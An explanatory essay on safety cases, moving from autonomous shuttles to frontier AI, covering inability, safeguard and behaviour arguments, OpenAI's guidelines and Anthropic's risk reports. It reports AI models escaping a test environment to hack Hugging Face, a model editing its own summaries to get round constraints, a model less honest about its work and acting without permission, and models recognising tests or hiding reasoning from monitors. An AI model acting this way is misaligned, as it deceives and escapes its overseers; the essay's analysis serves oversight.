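Habli and colleagues point out that researchers have not established whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost either. This is fair, but it isn't evidence that safety cases work. The same paper cites a 2017 NASA-sponsored report by Rinehart and colleagues on the benefits that supporters claim. The report examined what it means for an assurance case, the broader term for a safety case, to "work", drawing on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Such a study can show why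 people value the method and how they think it helps, but it can't show that the method reduces deaths.

Researchers could test whether safety cases help assessors find flaws without waiting for accidents. They could plant flaws in the documentation of a fictional shuttle, give some assessors a safety case and others the same material with a checklist, and count the flaws each group finds. If one group found 50% of the flaws and the other 70%, each group would need about 90 independent attempts at finding a flaw for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would cost far less than a year of writing safety cases for a large fleet. To learn whether writing the case had improved the design, researchers would also have to record what engineers changed because of it.

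### Safety cases for AI, and by AI

Bloomfield and Rushby have considered how assurance of systems that contain AI could go wrong. As Zhao summarises their work, a developer should reduce how much anyone has to trust a component that nobody can explain, rather than rest the argument on it. Independent monitors, diverse safeguards and simpler parts that engineers can analyse all help to do this. Their work concerns the safe use of AI in a particular setting, not whether an AI model is safe in general. For the shuttles, that would favour a simple emergency brake with its own sensor over more documentation on the pedestrian detector.

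A language model can write those thousand pages in an afternoon, which makes the old problem of padding worse. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices and to give the documents a "thud factor". Padding used to take the author some effort. Now 500 pages may take an hour to produce, but an assessor who spends three minutes on each page needs 25 hours to read them.

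The assessor may then ask a language model to review the document, which makes the review much less independent. Suppose a draft contains 20 flaws, 12 of which come from misconceptions that the writing and reviewing models share. If the reviewing model catches 80% of the other eight and none of the 12, about 14 flaws remain. A human assessor who caught 80% of all the flaws would leave four.

Language models are a safer choice for attacking an argument than for writing one. If a model invents support for a claim, the mistake may survive until somebody gets hurt, whereas a foolish objection only wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time. If a model raises 100 objections and 90 are worthless, an engineer who spends five minutes on each will find ten real flaws in a little over eight hours. A model's failure to find any flaws does not prove that the argument is sound, and a person still has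 to open the evidence behind every claim, whoever drafted it.

### What outsiders get to see

Most of these remedies depend on somebody outside the company seeing the whole case. Wagner and Carlan write that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk". The MOD, which owned the Nimrod, was in the same position because the manufacturer did not tell it how much work remained. The public usually sees even less, perhaps a summary with the favourable results, which has the same weakness as reporting ten passes chosen from 20 tests.

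Wagner and Carlan publish the first nine levels of their framework because they think safety should not be a competitive advantage. This lets outsiders criticise the reasoning, but the framework is a template and contains no evidence about any particular vehicle. Companies have reasons to withhold the rest of a safety case, since competitors could copy test methods and attackers could learn which sensor fails in which light.

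Neither reason justifies hiding the state of the hazard log. The shuttle company could publish how many hazards are closed, open and unclassified, how many it has accepted without further controls, the assessor's name, and any objections she has not withdrawn. A figure such as "40% open" would not help an attacker, but it would help a passenger or town councillor decide what to ask next.

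## Safety cases for general-purpose AI

The shuttle company can count its open hazards because its engineers know what a shuttle does and where it drives. Developers of general-purpose AI know much less about their models, because the same model can write software, answer medical questions and act as an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Developers and governments have nevertheless taken up safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

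### From company policies to safety cases

In September 2023, AI companies began to publish policies on how they would test models for severe risks and guard against them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an American research organisation, reports that sixteen companies committed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies. These policies set out what a company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, but someone still has to argue that a particular model is safe enough. Regulators had no rules for abilities that nobody had seen yet.

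Two papers proposed safety cases to fill this gap. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning it poses no unacceptable risk. Their proposal does not cover companies that build products on somebody else's model, so a hospital that buys a chatbot would need its own case.

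*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) rated sixteen possible arguments on whether a developer could make them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three criteria. The highest rated were monitoring, testbeds (trials of a safety technique on substitute models) and externalized reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text that people can read.

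OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists safety cases among its new processes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, also requires a safety review before staff can use a research model and another before public release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of ability. They left open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

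### The argument that the model lacks the ability

The simplest argument is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For example, a model that can't help anyone build a weapon needs no safeguards against that use. To make this argument, the developer needs tests of the ability, a threshold below which serious harm is implausible, and evidence that the testers elicited the model's best performance.

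An inability claim, which says that a model cannot complete a dangerous task, is hard to support with tests. Suppose a model completes the task in 2% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no success, but a user who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Better instructions or a new tool may also raise the success rate. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that its behaviour can change with scale, prompts and further training. Developers therefore need to test an inability claim again whenever the model, its prompts or its tools change.

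Models have also become too capable for the argument to hold. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical" ability, it requires safeguards during development too. By December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, according to a Bloomberg news item (Coulton, 2025). In August 2026 it determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity abilities, and in September it placed Astra at that level.

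OpenAI can therefore no longer rely on an inability argument for cybersecurity. The argument may still hold for other kinds of harm, so a developer should make a separate claim for each.

Some developers can instead argue that a model adds little to the danger that already exists. Lee and colleagues note that evaluators often have to rely on such comparisons because they have no stable standard of correct behaviour to test against. But the comparison gets easier to pass as other models get more dangerous, so the accepted danger can rise a little with each release, as it can with small updates to the shuttles' software.

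### The argument that safeguards prevent misuse

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that safeguards prevent users from accessing it. The usual safeguards are training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, checking who holds an account, and having staff look for misuse. The evidence comes mainly from red-teaming, in which experts try to break the safeguards, and from records of how quickly the developer fixes the weaknesses they find.

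An average failure rate is poor evidence for general-purpose AI because attackers look for failures. A shuttle with a weak camera meets low sun by chance, whereas an attacker keeps trying until something works and can then tell others. Safeguards can also share a weakness, as two cameras do in low sun. A disguised request may get past both the model and the filter, and it then works for everyone who copies it.

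How long a gap stays open is more informative. Suppose a skilled attacker needs two weeks on average to find a way through the safeguards, and the company closes each gap in a day. One attacker would have a working method about one day in 15. Ten attackers who pool their findings would have one about 40% of the time, even though the safeguards and the company's response are no worse.

This argument also depends on the model staying on the developer's computers. Anyone who obtains a copy can remove the filters and train the refusals away, so the case needs evidence that the model is protected against theft.

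### The argument that the model's behaviour can be trusted

A developer may instead claim that a model could do harm, even against its developer's wishes, but won't. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is assessing a version of this claim at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, lists its four parts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning covert work against its developer's intentions;
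- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The last claim supports the two before it, because finding no subversion means little if nobody could have detected it.

Unlike brakes, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose an untrustworthy model misbehaves in a fifth of the situations that it takes to be real. If it never recognises a test, ten tests have an 89% chance of catching it. If it recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in them, a hundred tests have only a 63% chance.

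Developers therefore want to read the model's reasoning as well as watch its actions. OpenAI recommends never showing this reasoning to automated graders during training, because a model rewarded for acceptable reasoning could learn to hide its intentions. InfoCom reports that OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable, so growing capability can weaken the behaviour argument too.

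Failing a behaviour test is much clearer evidence than passing one. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. The model was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

### Which of the seven parts carry over

The safety case for the shuttles starts from an operational design domain (ODD), a list of hazards and a rough idea of how often human drivers crash. A chat or agent model has no fixed ODD, and its developers have no agreed list of hazards and no long accident record.

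| Part of the shuttles' argument | Use for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Functional safety | Limited: it covers faults in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and stop commands, but a working model can still do harm |
| Operational risk | Only for a particular use, which the deploying organisation has to describe |
| Human factors | Mostly: people review alerts and approve agents' actions, and rare events dull their attention |
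| Emergency management | Mostly: staff still detect, stop, investigate and warn, but have less time |
| Safety management and culture | Nearly unchanged |
| Change management | Same method, but a supplier may make the change |
| Technical compliance | In part, because the rules are new and mostly concern the developer's processes |

Operational risk becomes manageable again once someone chooses a use for the AI. Lee and colleagues work through the example of a government system that helps evaluate tenders. Officials can describe the documents, staff and decisions involved, much as the shuttle operator describes its streets. The company that trained the underlying model can't describe these details for every customer.

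The accident record is missing partly because of how incidents are counted. In September 2026 OpenAI published six more incidents, including one in which a model altered its own working summaries to get round its constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing, but according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, it warned that its reports don't show how often models misbehave. OpenAI didn't report how much its models were used, just as most robotaxi companies don't report miles driven alongside their incidents.

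Safety management needs less change. Under the framework that OpenAI announced with those incidents, any employee can flag misbehaviour for investigation and ask the company to publish it, though technical staff decide whether to publish. An auditor could check a random sample of the reports, as at the shuttle depot.

Change management is harder for the customer because, as Lee and colleagues note, a supplier may update a model without notice. A hospital's safety case could then describe a version of a chatbot that is no longer in use. As an application condition, the hospital could require a fixed version and a month's warning of any update, and it could rerun its own tests before accepting the new version.

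OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is a compliance document that relates the company's practices to a California law on frontier AI and to the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models that only its staff use.

### The BIG argument

In 2025, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published a safety case pattern that covers an AI model together with the setting it is used in. They call it the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. It is balanced because it addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it links social, ethical and technical claims so that a reader can trace them and see who is accountable. It is grounded in established safety practice, which ties every claim to a context and requires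 more evidence where the risk is higher.

The argument joins ethical and organisational claims to claims about the system and the model. York's earlier methods supply much of the structure for the system and model claims, with SACE covering the system and AMLAS covering components that learn a narrow task. General-purpose models need further claims about the hazardous behaviour their wider abilities make possible.

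Suppose the shuttle company wants a general-purpose model to answer passengers who press the intercom while both remote assistants are busy. In outline, its argument could contain these claims:

- **Ethical:** a passenger with a speech impairment or little English gets help as good as anybody else's.
- **Organisational:** a named manager reads a sample of the conversations every week and can switch the model off.
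- **System:** the model can't open doors or move the shuttle, and any call about smoke or injury goes to a person.
- **Model:** it doesn't advise passengers to climb out into traffic, however often they ask.

If passengers hold 50 conversations a day and the model gives dangerous advice in one of 200, passengers receive dangerous advice every four days on average. More training might reduce the rate, but the company could also send every call from a shuttle halted between stops straight to a person, which removes most of the danger without changing the model. An argument about the model alone would leave out this cheaper measure.

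The pattern suits the shuttle company better than the model's developer, who can't write a system argument for each of many thousands of uses. The developer could list conditions that customers must accept, as railway suppliers do. But for an agent with open internet access, even the boundary of the system is hard to draw. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate on safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" and want to rethink its foundations.

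### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got round the controls, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

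Monitoring and response failed as well as containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July, 23 days after the alert, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

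A safety case for these tests would have needed claims that the environment would contain the models, that staff would notice if it didn't, and that they would then stop the models in time. The second and third claims matter most when the first is wrong, so tests in which containment held can't provide evidence for them. OpenAI could have checked those two claims with drills, as the shuttle company checks its control room.

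Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This rule is an improvement because an unexplained alert now stops the work by default.

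Even within an hour, an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions. The rule also creates a staffing problem like the shuttle control room's. If agents made a million runs a day and the monitors wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get about 42 false alerts an hour. At 20 minutes each, these would keep 14 people busy around the clock. OpenAI sends concerns to automated investigators first, which reduces the staff needed but makes the safety argument depend on those investigators. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored.

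### What OpenAI wants in a training case

In its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity appears at each level of ability.

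The guidelines have three parts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes much of the first, and Mowshowitz lists the headings of all three in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

- **Technical safeguards.** Developers review the training tasks and tune the automated graders so that a model earns nothing by cheating. They track whether it recognises tests, with thresholds that block progress. They attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model in training, keep records that nobody can alter, and run live monitors that can pause a run.
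- **Operational practice.** Staff record dissents and imagine beforehand how the run could fail. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve it. The developer states the residual risk and keeps the ability to pause or return to an earlier version.
- **Investigation.** After an incident the developer looks for the root cause, examines how it detected the problem and publishes the findings.

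These measures address much of what went wrong in July. But most of them describe the developer's conduct, so, as with a claim that a product was "developed to ISO 26262", the developer still has to explain how the measures together keep the risk low enough and what "low enough" means. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff or the public.

Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even when a safeguard blocks them. Developers would then have a leading indicator, like the shuttles' late detections, and could see how often models try to get past the sandbox. He would also add the board and technical staff to the people who can stop a run, because the three senior managers may share the same pressures.

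### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on individual Claude models. In its 2025 pilot report, it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage Anthropic's work or otherwise act against people's intentions in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. It based this conclusion on several lines of reasoning, including evidence about the model's goals, the model's limited ability to act undetected, and the monitoring around it.

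This is closer in form to a safety case than OpenAI's guidelines are, because it reaches a conclusion about one system and gives the reasons. The guidelines are more specific about what must happen before and during training, which a report on a finished model comes too late to influence. The word "risk" in its title also fits Haddon-Cave's wish for authors to manage risk instead of assuming safety.

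The conclusion is the weak part, because "very low" has no agreed meaning, like the "fair chance" of success given before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and because Anthropic chose the standard it judged itself against. METR reviewed the pilot and accepted the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning, which let readers weigh the disputed points for themselves.

### Who checks the evidence

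Critics object that developers design and run their own tests and decide what to publish. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy at many AI companies about safety measures and testing makes safety claims hard to verify and liability hard to assign. They propose documentation based on the liability rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and health care.

Even the measure of a model's abilities may come from its developer. Altman and Brockman want to base their ability thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but InfoCom reports that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore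 become more dangerous without crossing a threshold.

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, and it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

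Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who find this too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, thinks the company is quietly withdrawing Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

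Who chooses the employees to be interviewed affects what assessors can find. If 5% of employees know about a problem, an assessor who talks to 60 chosen at random has a 95% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the company chooses the 60, the chance could be zero. At Cruise, many employees knew about the dragging of a pedestrian before officials did.

METR also wants independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first, which makes sense because other developers need the basic facts quickly.

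OpenAI accepts much of the criticism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He calls for mandatory national requirements and independent assessment, and says OpenAI will slow or stop work that it can't make safe. Its pauses and the cancelled Astra release make that last promise somewhat more credible. But the company made those decisions itself, and an outsider can't tell how many runs it should have stopped but didn't.

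In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that OpenAI's proposals for regulation assume a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. A public assessor would also not risk losing a contract by reporting bad news, but it would need staff who can test the models and protect the developers' secrets. The institute considers liability for severe harm the hardest part to settle, and OpenAI's proposals include only one principle on it.
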